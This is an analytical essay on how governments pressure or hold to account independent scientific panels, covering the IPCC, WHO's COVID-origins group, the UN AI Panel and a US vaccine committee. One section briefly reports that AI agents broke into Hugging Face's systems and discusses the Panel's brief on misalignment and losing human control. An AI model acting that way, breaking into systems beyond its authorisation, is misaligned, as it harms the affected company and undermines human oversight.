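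Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, reports that India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya argued for more time at the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa. India wanted scientists from developing countries to have a meaningful part in the work, and said the IPCC's purpose was wider than serving one review. Saudi Arabia complained that overlapping reviews and closely spaced approval sessions would overwhelm governments with few staff. Russia wanted authors to have enough time to finish their drafts, and saw little risk that a delay would make the literature out of date. Kenya's main concern was the representation of developing countries.

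Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the possible schedules to four.

| Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | All three before the late-2028 summit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | Yes |
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | Yes |
| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | No |
| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | No |

The physical science volume would be ready by May 2028 under every schedule. The dispute is over the other two volumes, which deal more with what governments should do and pay for. Even the fast schedules would help less than their supporters suggest, because these two volumes would still miss the stocktake's technical phase, which ends in June 2028, and could inform only the political negotiations that follow.

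The case for more time has some merit. Before an online IPCC meeting in December 2026, more than 30 African countries warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad said afterwards that fewer than 10 had been able to take part, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). A ministry with two climate specialists would also struggle to review several long drafts at once. But as a group, the least developed countries, which tend to have the fewest specialists, want the faster schedule.

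Saudi Arabia and Russia export oil and gas, so a stocktake with less evidence on cutting emissions might suit them. An official from a developed country called some of the arguments for delay "quite obviously quibbling", according to The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026). The other side has political aims too, since many of its members want to use the reports to press for stronger targets. No IPCC rule settles the matter. Governments considered how to align the assessments with the stocktakes as early as 2017, but the group they set up to study this ended in deadlock.

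The IPCC decides by consensus, so governments that want a delay get one as long as members disagree. Its chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session. At the December meeting, governments postponed the decision until their next in-person session. Judged by Skea's deadline, the countries that wanted more time have in effect won, although nobody has formally rejected the 2028 schedules.

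The dispute also spread to the budget, because some governments objected to spending plans that seemed to favour a particular schedule. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without an agreed budget the secretariat may not spend even the money it already has. Governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027 early on 4 December, which Skea called a "severe compromise". A few governments were thus able to threaten the IPCC's work by refusing to approve spending, without withholding any contributions.

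### Data: the origins of COVID-19

In 2021 the World Health Organization set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, with 27 experts serving in a personal capacity. In June 2025 the group reported that most of the available evidence suggested the COVID-19 virus had reached people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not investigate or rule out a laboratory accident because it lacked the necessary information.

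WHO asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at markets in Wuhan, and information about research and safety at the city's laboratories. China did not provide this material, although its government says it has shared its data openly. The experts' independence could not make up for what was missing.

The group was right to report the gap without treating the refusal as proof of an accident. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that silence reveals bad news under certain conditions. If a seller can easily prove that a product is good, buyers who know this will assume that a seller who offers no proof has something to hide. But a government may keep records secret out of habit, national pride or fear of setting a precedent, even when the records would clear it.

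The members were also divided. In the group's first report, in 2022, three members, from Brazil, China and Russia, opposed further study of a possible laboratory accident. They said no new scientific evidence cast doubt on the conclusion of an earlier WHO mission to China that an accident was extremely unlikely. Shortly before the 2025 report came out, one member resigned and three others asked for their names to be removed from it. It is unclear whether they did so for similar reasons or because a government had put pressure on them.

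The UN AI Panel could face the same problem. Several governments test AI models and keep some of the results secret, and the resolution that created the Panel gives it no power to demand documents. The Panel could at least publish a list of what it asked for, from whom, and what it received. Readers would then know which questions it left open for lack of access.

### The US objection to the UN AI Panel

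The General Assembly adopted the Panel's terms on 26 August 2025 without a vote. That same day, the United States requested a vote on a text about the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States passed up the chance to oppose the AI resolution in the same way, though this does not show that it supported the Panel.

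In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the Panel's 40 members. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states recorded no position. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The US representative said that, "with sovereignty in mind", her country objected to the Panel "as currently constituted". She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In the American view, the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and stay out of technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. It also complained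 that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way".

The argument about authority is weak because the Panel cannot regulate or prescribe policy. It is more reasonable as a concern about the future, since governments could cite the Panel's findings when they negotiate rules. The complaint about selection is stronger, because the UN never published how it weighed expertise against the other criteria. The objection to the UN's mandate is a political position that governments are entitled to hold and that scientific findings cannot refute.

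The vote did not remove the two members listed under the United States, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. Both come from universities and did not need their government's approval to join.

### Renewal, donations and the secretariat

The Panel still depends on governments for its future. Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, the UN General Assembly "may" use its review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, to decide whether the Panel continues. The review is scheduled for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, a few months after the Panel's first comprehensive report is due. The word "may" leaves it unclear what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. The members' terms run until February 2029, so the Panel would probably continue until then.

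No single government can end the Panel by refusing to agree, because the Assembly can decide by majority vote. The Panel is safer in this respect than the IPCC's timetable was. But its members will write their first full report knowing that the same governments will soon judge it. The Panel would probably keep its majority if a finding annoyed only the United States, but it might lose that majority if a finding annoyed most developing countries, since they hold most of the votes.

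The Panel's funding also exposes it to pressure from governments. Three of its four voluntary contributors are governments, and any of them could stop paying. The UN's regular budget is not secure either, because the United States, which voted against the Panel's members, is responsible for 22% of it. If the United States pays late or not at all, the UN has less money for all its staff, including those who help the Panel.

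The Panel also relies on a secretariat that it did not choose. According to the United Nations, Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital technology, coordinates it with the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments had been unwilling to give the digital office this role and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies that work on AI. The final resolution mentions that group but does not say who should coordinate the work, so the present arrangement does not breach it, even if some of the governments that negotiated it are disappointed.

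There is no public evidence that the secretariat has tried to direct the scientific work, which is not its role. But its staff organise meetings, prepare papers and handle the press, so they can influence what a busy group discusses first. They also work for the Secretary-General, who needs governments' cooperation on many other matters. The Panel could reduce the risk by choosing its own head of secretariat, or by publishing a short record of the substantive help it requests.

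### The September brief as a test

The resolution lets the Panel write thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". The first brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, offers some evidence on whether the Panel chooses its own subjects in practice.

In February, China urged the Panel to make capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI, a "core issue". In June, the developing countries' bloc asked about technology transfer and affordable finance. The Panel instead wrote about a failure at a leading American company, and it is hard to see which government would have asked for that subject. The break-in happened months after the members were appointed, so no government could have had it in mind when it voted for them.

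The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by two companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. It describes practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments but does not recommend any policy. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. This restraint fits the Panel's mandate, though it also gives governments less to object to.

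Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the Panel began with this incident, and why it treated the break-in mainly as a problem with AI agents when it could have focused on careless security and corporate liability. They do not blame any government. The subject matches Bengio's long-standing concerns, so influence from inside the Panel is more likely. An account of who proposed the topic and which other topics the members considered would help answer these questions.

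The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published the brief as world leaders arrived in New York for the UN General Assembly's annual debate, and its press release lists two people from the UN's digital office as media contacts. The timing was useful for publicity but doesn't show that the office picked the subject. No government seems to have publicly endorsed or attacked the brief, so the Panel has not yet had to defend a finding against one. The Panel released the brief as an unedited version and plans to keep earlier versions online, so if a government does object, anyone can compare the texts and see what changed afterward.

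### Accountability or interference?

Governments create these panels, pay for them and answer to their own citizens for the results, so they may reasonably ask whether a panel follows its mandate, spends money properly and listens to people from poorer countries. A panel that could ignore all these questions would be independent, but nobody could correct it if it became careless or partisan.

A workable test of whether a government's demand is legitimate is whether it would make the same demand whatever the panel found. A demand for published rules on conflicts of interest passes, because the rules would apply equally to welcome and unwelcome findings, but a demand to replace the chair for reporting too much warming fails. Outsiders can look for two signs of a legitimate demand. The government can usually make it in public, with reasons, before anyone knows the conclusions, and it should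 accept the same rule when the rule benefits a rival.

Governments can give respectable reasons that are not their real ones. One way to test a stated reason is to offer a remedy for the problem and see whether they drop the demand. In the IPCC's timetable dispute, richer countries could pay for extra reviewers in developing countries, and the IPCC could lengthen the review periods. Its co-chairs have already tried a small concession, moving the last volume from July or August to September 2028. Governments refused it, but it gave them only a month or two more, so their refusal is weak evidence about their motives. If they also refused a generous offer, their concern about capacity would be harder to believe.

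By this standard, governments were entitled to replace Watson in an election, but a request to remove him because of his views on climate was an attempt at interference. The United States, like any member, may leave the IPCC and stop funding it. A government may also decide how its employees spend their working hours, but stopping federal scientists from contributing is harder to defend when it keeps evidence out of the assessment. China could have legitimate reasons to protect patients' privacy, but it could do so and still let a few experts examine the records in confidence. Refusing all access to data that could settle the question is interference, even if the data would embarrass no one.

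The American vote against the UN AI Panel's members is easier to defend, because the United States objected openly, gave its reasons, and acted before the Panel had produced any findings. The 2027 review could be defensible too, but the Assembly would have to separate it from the content of the first full report. It could do so by agreeing on its questions before that report appears in May, such as whether the Panel has published its procedures, arranged outside review and disclosed its members' interests. If governments choose the questions only after reading the report, the members will have reason to wonder whether the review is a punishment for a particular finding.

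## Whether independence earns trust and influence

Public trust in a panel, governments' acceptance of its findings and its effects on policy need separate evidence, because a panel can have one without the others. The public may trust a panel whose reports ministers never read, and a government may accept a finding without changing any laws. Supporters of independent panels usually assume that independence leads to trust and trust leads to influence, but neither step is certain.

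### Experiments on public trust

In *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy*, Mazepus and Rimkutė (2026) tested whether people value an expert body's resistance to political pressure. They gave 1,519 people in Slovakia and Finland a story in which the national parliament wanted the European Food Safety Authority, an EU agency, to change its advice on storing aged meat. Some participants read that the agency refused, and others that it gave in. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the agency and accepted its advice.

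Participants who read about a refusal rated the agency 0.65 points more independent, but not more legitimate. The average legitimacy rating was roughly 4.2 either way, and judging by the standard errors, the true difference is unlikely to be more than 0.2 points. Mazepus and Rimkutė suggest that some people may have seen the refusal as integrity, and others as unelected experts defying their parliament.

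A comparison group that read the same advice, with no mention of political pressure, rated the agency 4.64. The attack therefore lowered the agency's rating by about 0.4 points, and the rating did not recover when the agency stood firm. Endorsements from bodies such as WHO raised the rating by 0.2 points, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between the two countries. A message expressing care for consumers and their families also seemed to help a little, but every participant saw it, so part of the change may come from answering the same questions twice.

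If these results carry over to the UN AI Panel, a government's public criticism could reduce trust by more than members' personal-capacity status can restore. They might not carry over, because meat storage is a less frightening subject than AI, and people may care more about independence when they expect someone to take advantage of a panel that lacks it.

People seem to care who the experts are. Drummond, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Public perceptions of federal science advisory boards depend on their composition*, asked 900 American adults about a board that advises the US Environmental Protection Agency. Each participant read that 80%, 50% or 20% of the board's scientists came from industry and the rest from universities. Participants with average political views trusted the mostly academic board to be unbiased more than the mostly industrial one, by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale.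 The estimated gap was about 0.9 points for someone two steps more liberal than average on a seven-step political scale, and nearly zero for someone two steps more conservative.

Eight of the UN AI Panel's 40 members have company roles, the same 20% as on the mostly academic board. That may reassure many readers, but the experiment did not identify the companies that employed the scientists, and people might worry more about a Google employee assessing AI than about an unnamed industrial chemist.

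There does not seem to be a similar experiment on the IPCC, in which, for example, only half the participants learn that governments approve its summaries. A Spanish experiment, *The credibility of scientific communication sources regarding climate change*, found that the credibility of figures on carbon dioxide emissions varied with the type of institution that released them. But these institutions, which included governments, business associations and international bodies, differ in much more than their independence.

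Independence may also add little where trust is already high. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), a survey of 71,922 people, found that most people in most of those countries trust scientists. Specific failures may not change trust much either. *Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, reports no meaningful change in Americans' trust in environmental scientists after the IPCC's errors and the hacked emails.

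### What officials accept

Officials have more reason than the public to look at how experts work, because they have to act on the advice. Rimkutė and Mazepus (2023), in *A widening authority–legitimacy gap in EU regulatory governance*, studied 812 Dutch local councillors in late 2021. The councillors imagined a new pandemic in which the European Medicines Agency had approved a vaccine, then rated the agency's right to approve it and their own willingness to follow its recommendation.

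| What councillors read | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| The agency approved the vaccine | 5.99 |
| The same, with details of the independent scientific evaluation | 5.93 |
| The same details, but national politicians advised against the vaccine | 6.03 |
| The same details, but most local residents distrusted the evaluation | 6.19 |

None of the differences tested was statistically significant. Ratings were already near the top of the scale, so this is weak evidence that details of the science do not raise them. It is stronger evidence that political opposition does not lower them, because they had plenty of room to fall. But only about 11% of the invited councillors took part, and those who did strongly supported vaccination. About half of those who answered a comprehension question about the story got it wrong, though the results were similar among those who got it right.

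No version of the story described an agency that took orders, so the experiment shows that these councillors accepted an independent body but doesn't show that its independence was the reason. Carey Doberstein (2017) came closer to isolating the effect of the source by giving policy analysts in a Canadian provincial government research summaries and randomly varying which organisation had supposedly produced them. The analysts found research more credible when it seemed to come from a university than from a think tank or an advocacy group. Officials evidently use the source as a shortcut, as Cash and colleagues' account of judging "by proxy" would predict.

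### The American vaccine committee

On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. These outside experts advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Kennedy accused the committee of conflicts of interest and argued that replacing every member would restore public confidence. His replacements included vocal vaccine sceptics, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026), and the new committee voted to drop the long-standing recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine. In January 2026 the health department cut the number of vaccines it recommended for children from 17 to 11, as CIDRAP's *Federal judge blocks Kennedy’s changes to childhood vaccine policy* reports.

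Confidence does not appear to have recovered. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC's vaccine information at least a fair amount fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% in September 2025. Democrats accounted for much of the fall.

This fits the idea that people trust advisers less after a politician replaces them, but partisanship could also explain it. A Republican administration took over the CDC between the two polls, and Democrats might have lost trust in the agency even if every adviser had stayed. The parties already differed in Pew Research Center figures quoted by *Informal Education is Essential to Physics* (2025), with 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans trusting scientists to act in the public's interest. The polls also measured trust in the CDC rather than in the committee, and the administration dismissed the CDC's director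 in August 2025.

The committee's advice also changed, which makes the comparison harder still. Someone who thinks newborns should get the hepatitis B vaccine has a reason to distrust the new committee, however its members were chosen. To separate the effect of the dismissals from the effect of the new advice, a pollster would have needed to question the same people before the dismissals and again after them, but before the new members gave any advice. There was little time for the second poll, because the new members first voted less than three weeks after Kennedy dismissed the old ones.

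The reaction of state governments is easier to interpret as a loss of acceptance. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine recommendations. All four had Democratic governors, so partisanship may have contributed here too. But the states also needed advice that their doctors would follow, and they no longer expected it from the committee.

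Courts have considered whether the replacement was lawful, which is a separate question from whether it reduced trust. In early 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked the new appointments and the changes to the childhood vaccine schedule while the case continued. BioSpace's *Kennedy’s Vaccine Policy Overhaul Stymied by Federal Judge* reports that he called the removal a "procedural failure" and criticised Kennedy for skipping the rigorous screening that earlier members had gone through. American law requires such committees to be fairly balanced. The newsletter article *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, from Your Local Epidemiologist, reports that the court found meaningful vaccine expertise in only about six of the 15 new members.

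The government appealed. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, its lawyer argued that the committee could not meet because the court might block any new appointees too (Raymond 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The appeal judges had doubts about the order, and one said he could not tell what authority it rested on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). They do not seem to have ruled yet. The lawsuit has so far kept the disputed members out, but it has also left the country without a working committee. The UN AI Panel lacks even this protection, because no court can review the General Assembly's choice of members in the same way.

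### Why some assessments changed policy

Effects on policy are the hardest to measure, because nobody can rerun a negotiation without the scientific report. In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), a book of comparative case studies, Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson counted an assessment as influential if it changed laws, the problems governments discussed, who took part or the options they considered. They concluded that influence depended less on the report than on the process that produced it, and on whether each audience found that process relevant, credible and fair.

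Europe's work on acid rain is one of the best-known successes. In 1985 many European governments agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30% each, regardless of how much damage their own emissions caused. By 1994 they accepted different targets for different countries, which they negotiated with the help of a computer model called RAINS. Researchers at an institute near Vienna had built it to estimate where each country's pollution fell and how to reduce the damage most cheaply. National experts supplied data on emissions and on how much acid their soils and lakes could tolerate. Governments could therefore check the data used in the model, but they did not decide its results.

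The same assessments had much less effect in parts of central and eastern Europe, according to Stacy VanDeveer's chapter in the book. The assessments concentrated on problems that worried richer countries in the north and west, and governments further east often lacked the money and researchers to contribute much. Some took part largely to show that they belonged to Europe. Sulphur emissions there still fell steeply after 1989, but mainly because heavy industry collapsed, so the fall alone does not show that the assessments worked.

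These cases suggest that attendance is a poor measure of participation. A delegate with no data and no colleagues to consult at home can approve a text without learning much from it or being able to improve it. The cases also suggest that a panel can protect its calculations from government interference while still asking governments for evidence. The UN AI Panel could invite every government to submit data on how AI affects its people, without letting any of them edit the findings. That would answer part of the developing countries' case for involvement, but only if someone paid for data collection where governments cannot afford it.

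Such case studies cannot show how much independence itself contributes. Governments often commission assessments when they are already considering an agreement, and Nordic governments had been pressing for action on acid rain since the early 1970s. The researchers also knew the outcome of each case when they looked for its causes.

### Value judgements inside the findings

Even a panel that earns trust and influence faces the more basic objection that it makes political choices nobody authorised. Experts have to choose topics, define terms and decide how much evidence is enough, and evidence alone does not determine these choices. If the experts take no instructions from governments, no elected official makes these choices.

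Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, developed much of this argument in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the committees that advise American regulators. One of her cases is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to ban it because animal studies suggested that it caused cancer. The agency's scientific advisers thought the studies were too poor to support a ban, so it withdrew the proposal and asked for better ones. The advisers were giving a scientific opinion, but they were also in effect deciding that people should keep eating treated apples until better evidence arrived.

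Jasanoff argued that advisers and officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins, and that people gain authority when their claims are labelled "science". In her account, advisory committees worked best when they helped negotiate a version of the science that the agency, its critics and other scientists could all accept, rather than when they tried to stay out of policy altogether.

The philosopher Heather Douglas has made the point about evidence more precise, using an older idea called inductive risk. This is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim. Suppose a panel must decide whether to report that some AI system is dangerous. Let p be the probability that it is, M the harm from missing a real danger and F the harm from a false alarm. Reporting the danger does less expected harm than staying silent when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or in other words when

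p > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a panel should report the danger at any probability above 10%. If a false alarm would do nine times as much harm, the panel should report it only above 90%. Two panels that agree on the evidence and put the probability at 40% could therefore publish opposite conclusions because they disagree about which error would do more harm.

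A panel could try to avoid this by publishing the 40% and letting governments choose the threshold, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1956. That would help a great deal, but Douglas points out that similar choices come earlier in the research. Her example is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Before a panel reads the published count, somebody has already decided whether to call a doubtful growth cancer, which makes a false alarm more likely, or harmless, which makes regulators more likely to miss a danger.

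Douglas doesn't think this makes science a matter of opinion. She lets values affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not count as evidence. A panel member may require less proof of a danger because it would harm children, but wanting a law that the danger would justify is no reason to believe the danger exists.

The UN AI Panel made a choice of this kind when it listed AI-assisted biological weapons among the subjects with too little evidence for confident conclusions. That choice may well be right, but a member who feared an attack much more than unnecessary regulation could reasonably have wanted a stronger statement based on the same evidence.

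### The Panel's definition of AI

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises how the Panel defined AI, a choice that came before any finding, and compares its definition with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases, and the EU's AI law restored only the reference to design. The Panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of design, objectives or people.

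Salvaggio argues that this wording draws attention away from the companies that build the systems, and that policies based on the report will have the same blind spot. The wording could well spread, because the EU took most of its own definition from the OECD's. Tucker and colleagues made a similar complaint about the September brief.

The criticism applies less well to the report as a whole. Salvaggio quotes the report's statement that "design and deployment decisions" are the main drivers of harm from systems that influence people. A definition also doesn't have to assign blame. A law can define a car without mentioning carmakers and still hold them responsible for faulty brakes. Salvaggio also objects to the claim that AI systems "learn from experience", but computer scientists have used that phrase as a technical term for decades. The Panel was probably following the usual wording of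 its members' field, not trying to protect anyone.

That explanation still supports the general objection, because a panel of lawyers might have started its definition with who builds and sells the systems, and neither definition would be false. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) similarly argues that the report chose the wrong problem to solve. It treats countries' exclusion from the AI economy as the problem, he thinks, when wider use of AI could leave them more dependent on the same few companies.

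The General Assembly indirectly authorised these choices when it created the Panel and appointed its members, and any government can reject the Panel's definition of AI. But the Assembly left the members to choose their themes, terms and standards of proof, and few delegates can have thought about that definition when they voted.

### How a panel can answer the objection

The Panel's co-chairs rely mainly on separating findings from recommendations. At the July briefing, a journalist asked why the report had not recommended an international body to examine AI models before their release. According to UN Transcripts, Bengio answered that recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it did not prescribe policy.

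This restraint leaves governments to decide what to do. It cannot remove the values from definitions and thresholds, and it is hard to maintain even in a press conference. Guterres introduced the same report by telling governments "do not wait", and Ressa described what the members had agreed on as "alarming enough". McNeil reads a UN-backed fund for AI in the report as the Panel's "proposed response" to dependence on foreign technology, so at least one careful reader found a recommendation in it.

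A panel can also state its value choices openly. The UN AI Panel could print the definitions it considered and explain why it chose one, or say how probable a danger had to be before it appeared in the summary. Readers with other priorities could then adjust the conclusions. However, *Values in environmental research* reports preliminary evidence that scientists can lose credibility by acknowledging their values. In its experiments, Americans read about a scientist assessing bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics. The effect depended partly on whether readers shared the scientist's values and whether the conclusion went against those values. A panel that explains a threshold may lose less credibility than a scientist who announces a personal commitment, but nobody seems to have tested this.

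Widening participation addresses the complaint about authority more directly, because more of the people who live with the consequences help to make the choices. People who are not scientists, such as nurses, teachers or factory workers, could tell a panel which harms they think it would be worst to miss, and the experts could set their standards of proof accordingly. It is hard to decide who should speak for these groups. If governments choose, they gain influence over the agenda, and if the panel chooses, it may pick people who agree with it. Choosing participants by lottery, as citizens' assemblies do, would avoid both problems, but a panel that wants to hear from 193 countries and report every year could do this for only a few questions at a time.
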